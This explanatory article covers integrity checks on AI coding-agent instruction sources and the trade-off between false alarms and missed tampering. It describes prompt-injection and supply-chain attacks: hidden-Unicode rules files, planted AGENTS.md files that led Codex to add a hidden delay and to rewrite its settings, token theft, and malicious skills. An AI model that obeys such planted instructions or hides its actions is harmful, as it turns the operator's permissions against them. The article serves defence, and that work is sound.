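# Integrity checks on AI agent instruction sources: false positives versus missed tampering

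## What steers an agent and the two ways a check can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call other software. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and some operations teams let them restart servers and release software. People steer an agent partly by typing requests. The agent also loads *instruction sources*, which exist before the request and steer what it does. These are files (such as project rules), settings, tool definitions, skills (installable folders of instructions) and notes the agent saved for itself.

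Anyone who can edit an instruction source can change the agent's behaviour without modifying the model. *Tampering* means changing an instruction source, or planting a new one, to make the agent act against its operator's wishes. An *integrity check* is any automated test of whether an instruction source is what the operator approved. Such a check can let a malicious change through or block a legitimate one, and making it stricter usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

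### How a session starts

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the details of a task have to be in its context window, the text it works from when it produces an answer. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the program around the model the harness. The harness supplies tools, requests permissions, loads saved notes and adds text to the context window before the user types anything.

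Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists the text Claude Code loads, in order, with representative sizes in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The system prompt, which holds the vendor's core instructions, comes first at 4,200 tokens. It is followed by the agent's saved notes (680), facts about the machine (280), the names of tools from outside servers (120), one-line descriptions of the available skills (450), the user's personal instruction file (320) and the project's instruction file (1,800). The user's request to fix a login bug comes next at 45 tokens, about 0.6% of the text in front of the model at that point.

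Agents continue to load instructions after start-up. Anthropic explains that Claude Code loads a subfolder's instruction file when the agent reads or edits another file in that subfolder. Skills and tool definitions also load in full only when the agent needs them. A check that inspects the context window only at launch will therefore miss part of what steers the session.

The order of instructions also matters, though not always dependably. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a global file first, then at most one file per folder from the top of the project down to the user's working folder. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, later text overrides earlier text because it appears later in the combined prompt. Claude Code also reads general instructions before specific ones, but Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.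 An attacker can therefore add a line that overrides an approved one without changing the approved line.

Everything in a model's context window is text. Whether the model treats a passage as an order or as information depends on where the harness puts it and how the developer trained the model to rank it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions, which gives each instruction a level of authority based on whether it comes from OpenAI, the developer or the user. Tool outputs rank below all of these. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a default rule that the model must treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions".

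Instruction files, by contrast, are meant to direct the agent. Claude Code delivers its instruction file as a user message just after the system prompt, and NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents treat such files as trusted context by design. So an agent treats "skip the tests" in the project's own file as an instruction, though it ought to treat the same words on a web page it fetches as data.

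Models learn this ranking in training and sometimes fail to follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports a diagnostic study by Kariyappa and Suh that found such failures in reasoning models too. Better training would help against hostile text in web pages and tool outputs, but much less against tampering, because a model that ranked its sources perfectly would still give a tampered project file the authority of the genuine one. It might refuse an order that was plainly harmful or that conflicted with a higher rule, but most sabotage that is useful to an attacker is less obvious.

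### The five kinds of instruction source

A University of Maryland lecture on configuring Claude Code sorts the files by what the agent should know, what it may do and what it can use. Splitting them further into five kinds helps with checking, because the kinds differ in who writes them and how they reach the model.

*Instruction files* contain plain-text rules for a project or a person and are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. One of OpenAI's sample lines is "Always run `npm test` after modifying JavaScript files." GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced that Copilot's agent also reads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, so a single edited file can steer agents from several vendors.

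*Settings and start-up commands* decide which permissions the agent has and which programs run around it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks, which are commands or prompts that run automatically at fixed points in a session. A shortened example from OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* is `command = '/usr/bin/python3 .codex/hooks/pre_tool_use_policy.py'`, which runs a policy script before the agent uses the shell. An attacker who edits a line like this doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the harness runs the command directly. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines project code that can run after the user has marked a folder as trusted but before they have asked for anything.

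*Tool servers* are programs that give an agent tools and describe those tools to it, usually over an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The description is an instruction source because the model uses it to decide which tools to use and how. For example, a description might read "`restart_service`: restarts a named service; ask the user first if it is in production." This text comes from the running server, so it can change even when no file in the project does.

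An *agent skill* is an installable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A deployment skill might contain the line "Build the release, run the smoke tests, then deploy to staging." At start-up, Claude Code shows the model only a one-line description of each skill, then loads the full instructions when the skill is used.

*Saved memory* consists of notes that the agent writes for its own later sessions, such as "The API tests require a local Redis instance." Claude Code saves these notes by default in local sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. A note can take effect before anyone has read it.

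Other vendors draw much the same boundary. Before a user trusts a project folder, Google's command-line agent lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and setting overrides it finds there, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*.

### Three questions a check can answer

Checking an instruction source involves three separate questions: has the content changed, did an authorised party change it, and is it harmful?

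Software checks whether an instruction source has changed by comparing its current text with an *approved baseline*, a previously recorded version. It usually compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that differ if even one character of the text differs. This takes little compute and is very reliable for the files it covers, but those files must be chosen carefully. If someone adds a file named AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads it instead of the AGENTS.md beside it. The agent then follows different text even though the fingerprint of AGENTS.md still matches.

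Signatures, account permissions and version-control records can establish who made or published a change and with what authority, but not whether the change was good. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, mentions a self-propagating campaign on the npm package registry whose packages had "perfectly valid provenance". Checking authority is much less useful for saved memory, because the agent is the authorised writer. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, formalise this. For any file R that the agent must rewrite to function, the set of attack operations A(R) is contained in the set of legitimate operations L(R), written A(R) ⊆ L(R). A hijacked agent corrupts its notes with the same writes, under the same account, that it uses to keep them up to date.

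Whether the content is harmful depends on its meaning, so a scanner, another language model or a person has to read the text and judge it. Any of them can flag harmless text or miss harmful text.

The three answers are independent of each other. For example, suppose a team lead who is allowed to edit AGENTS.md has approved the instruction "Upload failed-test logs to logs.example.com."

- The team lead moves the logs to a new company server and edits the address. An authorised person made the change and the text is harmless, but the content has changed.
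- A contractor's account with no right to edit the file alters the line and then restores it. The content matches the baseline and is harmless, but the last writer had no authority.
- Nobody touches the file, but the company lets the domain lapse and a stranger registers it. The content matches and its author had authority, yet the agent now sends internal logs to the stranger.

Each of the three questions only approximates "is this tampering?", which depends on what the person making the change intended. A change check used alone is an especially rough approximation, since every legitimate update also sets it off. It becomes useful when it feeds an *approval gate*, which lets a change take effect only after a person or a rule accepts it.

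### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a legitimate update that a check flags or blocks. *Missed tampering*, also called a false negative, is a malicious change that passes the check. The table shows how an imaginary check handles 1,000 updates, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Check flags it | Check lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 (caught) | 1 (missed tampering) | 10 |
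| Legitimate | 99 (false positives) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all updates that are malicious, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of malicious updates that the check catches, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate updates that the check flags or blocks, here 99 of 990, or 10%.

A false positive rate of 10% means that the check flags a tenth of the harmless updates, not that a tenth of its alarms are false. Of the 108 alarms in the table, 99 (about 92%) are false, so a reviewer has to open twelve on average to find one real attack. If the base rate fell to 1 malicious update in 1,000, a check with the same error rates would still raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 updates but would catch only 0.9 attacks on average.

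Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The check in the table is right about 900 of the 1,000 updates, but a check that passed every update would be right about 990 and miss all 10 that were tampered with.

How often a source changes matters as well as the check's error rates. A team may edit its instruction file once a week, while an agent may write to its saved memory several times a day. A false positive rate that nobody notices on the instruction file could cause too many false alarms to tolerate on the saved memory.

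### What each error costs

Missed tampering leaves the operator with an agent that follows an attacker's instructions using the operator's permissions. In a test by NVIDIA, a malicious library overwrote AGENTS.md, and Codex then added a five-minute delay to a program and kept it out of the summary. Tampering can also affect later sessions, because Claude Code rereads the project's instruction file at the start of each session and whenever it condenses a long conversation. Version control spreads the altered file to every colleague who updates their copy of the project. If the operator records the altered text as the new baseline, the change check will accept it from then on and flag a return to the original.

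Each false positive does less harm than a missed case of tampering, but false positives happen far more often. A blocked update may contain a fix, and the agent keeps following the old text until someone releases the update. Outdated instructions are themselves a problem, and Anthropic's audit command for instruction files looks for references to commands that no longer exist and for files that contradict each other. A mistaken refusal can also go unnoticed. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a shared project's instruction file imports text from outside the working folder. If the user declines, those imports stay off and Claude Code does not ask again.

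Enough false positives lead to missed tampering, because staff who meet a check that is usually wrong learn to click through it or find a way around it. For example, Claude Code has an approval step for shared rules, but a documented alternative is to keep the rules in a personal folder, where they load without approval and apply to every project on the machine. This is a reasonable convenience, but an impatient team will use it to avoid the approval step, and a malicious change that arrives this way is never checked.

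*Infrastructure access* means permissions that let an agent change servers, cloud resources, deployment systems or production data. An agent that can only merge code has infrastructure access in practice if every merge triggers an automatic release.

Such access makes both errors more harmful. One of OpenAI's sample rules for a payments team is "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel" (rotating a key means replacing it with a new one). If an attacker deletes that line from the instructions of an agent that holds no credentials, the deletion does little harm. An agent that can replace live keys might then do so in the middle of the day without warning anyone, causing payments to fail. Colleagues can revert a bad code edit in minutes, but deleted production data may be unrecoverable.

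A false positive also does more harm when the agent has more permissions. Suppose an engineer adds the line "Do not deploy to the eastern cluster until the disk replacement is finished," and the check holds it for review until the next morning. The delay is harmless if the agent only drafts code, but an agent with deployment rights may release to the eastern cluster that night while following every instruction it has.

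## Listing the instruction sources and how each can be tampered with

A check protects only the sources it covers, so the operator starts by listing everything the agent loads. For each source, they need to know who can write to it, how often it legitimately changes, when the agent loads it, and what a malicious change could affect.

### An inventory for one operations agent

Suppose a company runs an operations agent that can restart services and make changes to the company's cloud account. The agent has an instruction file, a settings file, two tool servers, twelve third-party skills and a memory folder. The company's platform team wrote the tool server that restarts services, and an outside publisher maintains the one that applies cloud changes. The change rates below are invented, but a real team could calculate its own from a few months of version history.

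| Source | Who can write to it | Legitimate changes a month | When the agent loads it | What a malicious change could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Six engineers with merge rights, build scripts, the agent | 4 | Start of each session | Everything the agent may do |
| Settings file | Two administrators, any program under the agent's account | 1 | Start of each session | The agent's permissions, and commands that run without the model |
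| Restart server (in-house) | The platform team | 2 | Tool names at the start, full descriptions when needed | Every service it can restart |
| Cloud server (third-party) | Its publisher, and the publishers of every package it depends on | 1 | Tool names at the start, full descriptions when needed | The cloud account |
| Twelve skills | Their outside publishers | 12 | One-line descriptions at the start, full text on use | Everything the agent may do |
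| Memory folder | The agent | 150 | Index at the start of each session | Everything the agent may do in later sessions |

The memory folder accounts for 150 of the 170 monthly changes. A check that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate updates would raise about 15 false alarms a month there and about 2 on everything else combined.

The writers column should include everyone and everything able to change a source, which usually means more than the people who are supposed to change it. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity keep on a user's machine, and notes that they are often accessible within the user's security context. A malicious package running under the same account can therefore usually edit them.

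Teams also give away write access for convenience. *anywhere agents*, a published configuration kit, refreshes the shared AGENTS.md, skills and settings before the first turn of every Claude Code session, so whoever controls the shared copy can write to all three. Some projects on GitHub leave notes for their own agents in public discussion threads, hidden from human readers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI agents, found in a search of about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments. In two thirds of them, projects were passing claims, hand-offs and instructions to their own agents, and 47 of the hidden texts recorded approvals or bypassed checks. If the operations agent acts on notes like these, they belong in the inventory, with "anyone who can comment" in the column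 for writers.

A tool server can change much more often than its version number does. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had configured to run one fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, though nobody changed its configuration. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, because the launcher fetched the underlying packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. If the cloud server in the table behaved the same way, the code it runs would change about twelve times for each monthly release. Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation pulled dependencies from a public registry at each launch, install or image build.

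The systems and data that a malicious change could reach depend much more on the agent's permissions than on the source's apparent purpose. A skill that formats incident reports loads into the same session as the tools that alter the cloud account. According to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious one gains complete control over the agent's identity and can act through its authenticated sessions. The agent may also be able to read credentials that nobody meant to give it. In a test by Backslash Security, a malicious AGENTS.md in a copied repository got Codex to read the user's cloud keys and package-publishing tokens. The tool servers on Corelight's workstation could reach the firewall and ten other management systems, and over one week they connected to these systems more than 1,600 times in total.

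Finding every instruction source takes some searching. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) counted 116 instruction and hook files in 43 repositories at a single firm. Tool servers are harder to find, partly because agents install them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on session transcripts in which coding agents installed or suggested servers that their maintainers had abandoned. In 98% of those sessions, the agent had apparently taken the package name from the model's training data. Glow Labs, which did the research, looked only at sessions involving an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't measure how common this is across all sessions. A server installed this way doesn't appear in any dependency file or software inventory, so the operator has to look for it on the machine itself.

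### Five classes of tampering

An attacker can alter an approved file, plant a new one, publish a source that is malicious from its first installation, make a trusted source malicious in a later update, or get the agent to rewrite its own files. These types of attack differ in what an integrity check can find, and several of the attacks below belong to more than one type.

### An approved file altered

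A comparison with the approved baseline will flag any edit to an approved file. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the edit, and may not review it carefully. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, observes that AGENTS.md files rarely get the scrutiny teams give to the configuration of their automated builds.

In March 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) disclosed the Rules File Backdoor, an attack that even a careful reviewer could have missed. Researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file, a type of instruction file that Cursor and GitHub Copilot read, using Unicode characters that a language model can read but a screen does not display. Someone reviewing the file in a GitHub pull request saw only harmless coding advice. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under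 the attacker's control without mentioning it.

Cursor and GitHub both said at first that users were responsible for what they accepted. Cursor kept to that position after seeing a fuller demonstration. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its site for any file that contains hidden Unicode text, which makes the original trick much easier to spot there.

Attackers can also hide text in HTML comments, which GitHub never shows on a rendered page. HTML comments contained almost all the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments. Only 43 of their 2,281 findings there (about 2%) were attacks, so hidden text alone is weak evidence of tampering. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any after they removed the HTML comments.

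### A new file planted

A check that looks only at listed files will miss a planted one, such as an AGENTS.override.md.

NVIDIA's demonstration, in which a malicious library made Codex add a delay to a basic Go program, worked this way. The library created an AGENTS.md during the build. (The same write would have replaced an existing file, which would put the attack in the previous class.) The library first checked whether it was running inside Codex and did nothing if it wasn't, so a developer testing it on an ordinary machine would have seen no odd behaviour. The new file was untracked, so version control had no record of it. A check of the repository before the session would have found nothing wrong. To catch the file, a check has to run after the build and look for instruction files missing from the inventory.

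OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the attacker could already run code in the build environment. However, the planted file extends the attacker's reach beyond that environment, because an agent following its instructions can write a pull request that people then merge.

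In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, found a planted file on a customer's machine. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. A web page can save a file there without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they have no such check for plain text.

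*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that Forever could not determine how this particular file reached the customer. A web page is a plausible but unconfirmed route, which the company later demonstrated. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says that the news site BleepingComputer verified a demonstration in which a page delivered a harmless file.

Forever then measured how often agents obeyed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the results:

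- Codex, opened in a Downloads folder it already trusted, ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.
- Claude Code followed a different file, which the researchers wrote themselves, about 50% of the time. That file redirected the agent's traffic to a server under their control. In about a fifth of tests they could also run code within the same session.

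These are a vendor's tests of a threat that its product addresses, and no independent group is known to have repeated them. The two rates come from different files with different aims, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two agents. They suggest that a well-disguised file has a good chance of working if an agent starts in the folder that contains it. Agents start fairly often in Downloads, where such a file could arrive. About half of Forever's customers ran a coding agent there, and Claude Code started there more than 1,300 times. An operator can largely prevent this kind of attack on the operations agent by letting it start only in folders on the inventory.

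Planted settings can take effect even earlier than planted instructions. The Finnish technology site ETN reports that the security company Check Point found project files that could start a command or a tool server before the developer saw any warning, and that the flaw has since been fixed.

### Malicious from the first installation

If a source is malicious when the operator installs it, the approved baseline is itself malicious. Every later comparison will match.

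The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency traders and social media managers. Their convincing documentation tricked people into downloading the malware themselves, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

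VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a later, much higher but less certain count, attributing 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. At the time, any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, so confirming that a skill came from its stated publisher was little evidence that it was safe.

The share of malicious skills varies widely by registry and date. Koi's figures work out at 12% of ClawHub. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. When they rechecked those 157 by hand, they could confirm only 95. An operator picking twelve skills at random would have had about a 78% chance of getting at least one malicious skill from ClawHub in that first week of February, compared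 with about 2% from the larger collection, even using the higher count of 157. Nobody picks skills at random, but the choice of registry clearly affects how many malicious skills a check has to catch.

Attackers have since become better at imitation. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign running since July 2026 that copies well-known skills, adds words such as "improved", and leaves most of their functions working. On Windows the copies also install a password stealer. Researchers at AIR Security counted 487 affected public repositories on 26 November. One infected skill was still in a public directory, where three automated security services had all passed it.

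Tool servers have the same problem. Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports two figures, apparently for the MCP servers that Ox flagged: 82% were malicious in the first version observed, and 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot inspect the code.

### A trusted publisher's later update

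Here the operator did approve a good version, and comparing the current version with it can reveal the change. But updates from a trusted publisher are routine, so people tend to accept them without reading them.

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account inherits that trust. In a developer's blog post, *The litellm supply chain attack*, Gus (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 two releases of litellm, a Python package with 97 million downloads a month, contained malicious code, and that the compromise reached MCP servers. Gus thinks the attacker had probably taken over the maintainer's account, and notes that neither release had a counterpart in the project's GitHub repository. The 2025 incident with Amazon's Q coding extension is another example of this class.

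Settings files can help an attacker get such an account. ETN reports that Check Point found Claude Code's local settings file in 428 of about 46,500 published packages. Developers had included the file by accident, and about one in 13 of these files contained working credentials for npm, GitHub or Hugging Face.

Other attackers attract their own users before tampering with a skill. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs found attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

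Pinning a source to one exact version should hold such an update back until someone accepts it, but the pin may not cover the source's dependencies. Corelight's server kept the same version number through all 15 sets of dependencies. A hijacked release may be live for only minutes or hours, but a server that rebuilds every couple of days has many chances to pick one up. Corelight then froze five servers, installing each once from a list of package fingerprints, and their installed packages never changed over 457 starts in two weeks. Freezing also holds back wanted updates. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. The agent's own software can also undermine a pin. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let a malicious plugin replace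 a trusted one despite the pin, and users had to update the agent to fix it.

A skill can also change its effect while its file stays the same. In June 2026, AIR Security built a harmless test skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own account, reached 26,000 agents. The skill told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and AIR changed the content there after the reviews. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the skill's path through the pull request, review and file that remained on GitHub. A fingerprint of the installed skill would have matched both before and after the change. The inventory should therefore list any address from which a skill loads instructions as a separate source.

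### The agent induced to rewrite its own files

The file in the Downloads folder did its most lasting damage by getting the agent to change its settings. Before starting on the user's task, Codex changed its own computer-wide configuration. Every later Codex session, in any project, then ran the attacker's command, so deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have stopped the attack. In the Claude Code test, the agent saved a settings change that the researchers' file presented as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent the user's login token to the researchers, who could then use the account.

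A change check can catch tampering in a file that seldom changes. The example agent's settings change about once a month, so an administrator can review every edit. Some edits will be innocent, since an agent has to change its own configuration when a developer asks it to set up a tool server. The memory folder is much harder to check this way because it receives 150 legitimate notes a month.

However, the operations agent doesn't need to edit its instruction or settings file. NVIDIA recommends limiting which configuration files an agent can write, which for this agent means giving it write access only to the memory folder. The agent can then tamper with itself only through that folder, so the operator can concentrate the content checks there.

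### Which checks could catch each class

The table assumes each check works as intended and covers the source. "Possibly" means the result depends on a person or program judging the text correctly.

| Class of tampering | Comparison with the approved baseline | Check of who wrote or published it | Scan of the content | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved file altered | Yes | Only if the writer had no right to change it | Possibly | Possibly, if the display reveals hidden text |
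| New file planted | Only if the check also looks for unlisted files | Yes, if every file must have a known author | Possibly | Only if a gate holds new files back |
| Malicious from the first installation | No, because the baseline is malicious | Rarely, because almost anyone can become a publisher | Possibly | Possibly, before installation |
| Trusted publisher's later update | Yes for files and packages it covers, no for text fetched from elsewhere | Not if the attacker controls the publisher's account | Possibly, if the scan runs again at each update | Possibly, if pinning holds the update back |
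| Agent rewrites its own files | Yes for settings, but in memory every legitimate note also sets it off | No, where the agent is an authorised writer | Possibly | Possibly for settings, but memory changes too often |

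## Verifying who published an update

A signature check flags only updates that no approved publisher signed, while a comparison with the approved baseline flags every update, malicious or not. If every publisher signed its work, the operations agent's twelve skill updates a month could take effect without the twelve new approvals that a baseline comparison would require. Publishers would in effect be approving their own updates, so the check depends on their honesty and on how well they protect their keys.

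### How a signature check works

A publisher creates signatures with a private key and hands out a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes how the agent platform Enclawed uses such keys before it connects to a tool server. Enclawed's six steps work for any instruction source.

1. Normalise the content. The publisher's software puts the text into a standard form, so that trivial differences don't affect the result. Enclawed sorts the fields of the server's identity document and leaves out the signature itself.
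2. Hash it. The software computes a fingerprint of the standard form. Enclawed's signature algorithm, Ed25519, does this internally.
3. Sign the hash. The publisher signs the fingerprint with the private key and ships the signature with the source.
4. Distribute the key. The operator obtains the public key by a separate route and adds it to a list of trusted keys. If the key arrived with the file, an attacker could replace both. Enclawed locks its list after start-up.
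5. Verify at load time. The operator's software normalises and hashes the copy it is about to load, then tests the signature against the public key. Enclawed also checks that the key is on the list, has not expired and has the authority to vouch for this server.
6. Record the result. Enclawed logs every decision, and each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit to the log is detectable.

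In Metere's tests, Enclawed rejected every forged document that a language model had written to fool it. The signed document covers the server's name, publisher, version and permitted data, but not its tool descriptions, so a server can pass the check whatever those descriptions contain. Enclawed limits the damage by letting the agent call only tools that the operator has listed by name.

A skill is easier to sign in full because it is a folder of files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature file, `skill.oms.sig`, that covers every file in the folder, including instructions and scripts. To check the signature, the operator downloads NVIDIA's root certificate and runs a command against the installed copy. NVIDIA tells publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it, and warns that signing "does not prove a skill is safe."

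With Sigstore, a signing system already common for open-source packages, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the release, and how a public log records the signature. The operator then checks that the expected account signed it.

A signature can also cover a *provenance record*, which describes how a release was built. SLSA is a framework for such records, and in-toto is the format they use. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the build service, the build instructions and the fingerprints of the dependencies. The two malicious litellm releases had no counterpart in the project's GitHub repository, so a rule that accepted only packages with provenance from that repository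 would have blocked them, provided the attacker controlled only the package registry account. An attacker who can run the project's own build gets a genuine record, as in the npm campaign whose packages had valid provenance.

### Pinning and lockfiles

A pin holds a source at one exact version until somebody edits the pin. A version number is just a label, so a stronger pin also records the package's hash.

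A *lockfile* extends this to everything the source depends on. A program finds the direct and indirect dependencies and records the version, origin and hash of each. The team commits this list to version control. Each time the installer runs, it fetches exactly what is on the list and refuses any item whose hash differs. To update, someone generates a new lockfile and a colleague reviews the differences. Corelight's five frozen servers worked much like this, whereas its original pin fixed only the top-level version.

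Like a hash baseline, pins and lockfiles therefore hold back any new release, whether it comes from an honest publisher or an attacker. The operations agent receives 13 third-party updates a month (12 for skills and 1 for the cloud server). Lockfiles would require an approval for each of them, while signatures alone would require none.

For skills, compiling the list is the hard part. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills. Only 20% gave a version number, and only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies, although 37% depended directly on another skill, a package or an outside service. One skill for designing retro web pages declared no packages, but it did declare three other skills, which together brought in 1,754 packages. The lockfile also needs each skill's repository, path and hash, because 59% of skills shared a name with at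 least one other skill, nearly always with different content.

Even a carefully prepared lockfile may be incomplete. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that agents load a skill's extra files only when they need them, and that its scripts may find their own dependencies. The full set may not exist when the operator installs the skill, or even when the agent activates it.

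### What these checks miss

A signature can be valid even if the publisher is malicious or an attacker has stolen the key. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents and also keeps data from earlier calls. When the agent later sent an invoice to the approved text-reading service, the tool added confidential data from those calls. The data leaked in all three trials with a valid signature and a pinned publisher key. It also leaked in all three trials when the researchers added a defence from Meta that restricts which addresses a tool can contact, because the service's address was approved.

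The researchers wrote the tool to pass a signature check, so these results don't indicate how common such attacks are. Their defence gives each call only the data that its destination may see, and they detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. The defence does not stop a tool from sending a harmful command to a permitted destination, which is a greater worry than leaks for an agent that restarts servers.

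A source that was malicious from the start also passes a signature check. For example, the publishers of the malicious ClawHub skills could have signed them. Signatures would have helped somewhat after the discovery, because an operator could then have rejected everything signed with the same key.

Signature checks also miss instructions fetched from the web, because a signature covers the address in a skill but not the text at that address. AIR Security's test skill would have passed a signature check for this reason. An operator can prevent this by accepting only skills that ship with all their instructions, or by recording a hash of the fetched text, though the hash check would flag every legitimate edit to the page.

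Text can also change between verification and use. If the harness verifies AGENTS.md only at launch and a malicious library overwrites it during the build, as in NVIDIA's demonstration, the agent may load unverified text. The harness should verify the file every time it loads it and give the model the same bytes it verified. NVIDIA suggests protecting the file itself with endpoint security tools such as Santa. Metere describes the same kind of attack by a tool server, which presents harmless definitions when the agent connects and changes them before the agent calls a tool. The software documentation page *tool definition pinning* describes an adapter that fixes the definitions for the length of a session, but a description that was already malicious when first read stays in place.

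Finally, a tool can behave differently while its version and description stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 real tools over eleven weeks with their versions pinned. The responses of seven tools changed, in three cases after the same version was reinstalled. Nothing suggests these changes were malicious, but a fingerprint of the description would have missed them all.

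ProbeID records a tool's responses to test inputs at approval, then repeats some of the inputs later and compares the responses. In a test on deliberately altered tools, requiring exact matches on at least 64 inputs rejected every altered tool whose change the recorded inputs could expose. Two others always passed because no recorded input triggered the change. The unaffected tools all passed, though an honest update that changed a tool's responses would presumably fail. Each test input is a real call to the tool, so the operations team would have to run the check on a copy of the restart server that cannot reach production.

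### What they wrongly block

An expired key can make a check reject unchanged text. Enclawed refuses a server as soon as its signer's key passes its end date. Every source signed with that key then fails at once, so the check may block nothing legitimate for a year and then block everything from one publisher in a single morning, which an average false positive rate would not show.

Key rotation causes a similar failure if the publisher starts signing with a new key before the operator has added it. Trusting both keys for a few weeks avoids this, but the operator needs to know why the key changed. If someone stole the old key, updates signed by the thief will still pass the check during those weeks.

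Sigstore's certificates expire soon after signing by design, so the verifier must compare the certificate with the signing time in the log. If it used today's date, it would reject nearly every release. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of agents with optional Sigstore signatures. The directory also checks that the signer's identity matches an expected pattern, so a publisher that renames its organisation would fail until the operator updated the pattern. AGNTCY's rules can also treat clock errors as violations, in which case a machine with the wrong time would reject valid signatures.

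Some failures don't involve the key. Enclawed denies access when it can't fetch the signed document, so an outage at the publisher's website looks the same as a missing signature. Urgent fixes are another problem, because the person who can sign may be asleep when an engineer needs to add the instruction "Do not deploy to the eastern cluster." The operator should agree in advance on a procedure for such updates.

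Strict folder checks also fail on harmless additions. If an NVIDIA skill's script saves a log in the skill's folder, the next strict verification should fail. The open-source verifier that NVIDIA recommends has an option to ignore unsigned files, but an attacker could then add a malicious file without failing the check. For example, a Python script that imports `requests` will usually load a file called `requests.py` from its own folder instead of the installed package.

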